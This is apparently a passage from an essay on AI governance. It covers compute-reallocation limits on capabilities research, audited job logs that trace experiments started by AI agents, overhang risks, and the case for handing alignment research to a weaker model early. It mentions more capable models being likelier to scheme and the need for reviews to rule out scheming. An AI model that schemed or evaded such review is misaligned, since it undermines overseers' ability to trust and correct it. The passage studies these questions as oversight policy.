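Amodei's latest principles for legislation, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A limit could be a waiting period before a lab uses a new model for research, like the one Anthropic has adopted, or a cap on loss, like Pachocki's. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that a lab uses to make AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

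Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each lab would log every computing job, including who ran it and on which chips. It would then sort the jobs into research that improves capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen think that extra precautions could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat, for example by running research on someone else's computers. Even without a limit, the logs would help reviewers of a handoff because they would record which AI agent had started each research job, so auditors could trace a chain of experiments back to the last person who made a decision.

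Sorting the jobs would be hard, especially for alignment research. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Much alignment research does both, so a strict limit could slow the work that a handoff is supposed to speed up. A looser definition would encourage labs to relabel their other research as alignment.

Unused progress could also build up under a limit. Larsen and colleagues warn that labs would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit ended, or someone stole the discoveries, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They still favour a limit on loss, because the delay buys time and governments might lift the limit gradually or not at all. Auditors could watch for this build-up by training some small models with the lab's newest methods and others with the methods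 used in its current products, then comparing the two. A widening gap would mean that the limit was delaying the use of better methods more than it was preventing their discovery.

Rivals also restrict how long a limit can last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably need international coordination. Amodei thinks pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how long alignment will take. A review body could benefit from a short domestic limit without settling that question, since an extra two months would let it finish a review it would otherwise have to abandon. Without China's participation,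 it could not count on a limit lasting much longer than that.

### The case for handing over early

Every remedy here takes time, and a careful lab may think it needs that time to deal with dangers from outside the lab. The fullest argument for an early handoff builds on Greenblatt's work. It starts with a responsible lab one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. Suppose a reckless rival is three months from an intelligence explosion. Dealing with that might require research that would take people 25 to 125 years, so the lab's AI would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as its staff. Running many copies of the AI day and night might achieve this, but if people had to understand and check the work, the speed-up might be only about ten times.

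On this view, the lab should hand over alignment research to a fairly weak model, partly because Greenblatt expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme. Stopping training at that point also leaves more of the lab's lead for testing the model and letting it work. A lab that waits for a stronger model uses more of its lead on training, then needs a still more capable model to finish the work in the time that remains.

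If the numbers are right and AI does research at 100 times human speed, a one-month review would set the lab back by more than eight years' worth of research. But the numbers are guesses, and most of the required speed-up comes from the guess that the work would take people decades. The research is also largely conceptual, and current models judge conceptual arguments worse than people do. A hundred years' worth of research guided by poor judgment could therefore leave the lab worse off than ten years' worth of good research.

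The argument is also wrong to treat a failed handoff after one month as no worse than one after six, because in those five months the rival might stumble or governments might reach an agreement. And almost any lab could say that a reckless rival was close behind. It cannot see inside the rival to check, and the rival may be saying the same about it. If both governments gave an international body access to the labs, it could find out whether either was really three months away, which might remove the emergency.

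The argument depends on knowing that the weaker model is not scheming, and skipping the review to save time would mean giving up some of the evidence for that. It makes more sense to start the review earlier, with the lab submitting its case for the weaker model months before it expects to need a handoff. Reviewers could then examine the model while people were still supervising its work, and most of the review would be finished if the emergency came. But the lab would have to hand over to that model and resist replacing it with a stronger one that nobody had reviewed.
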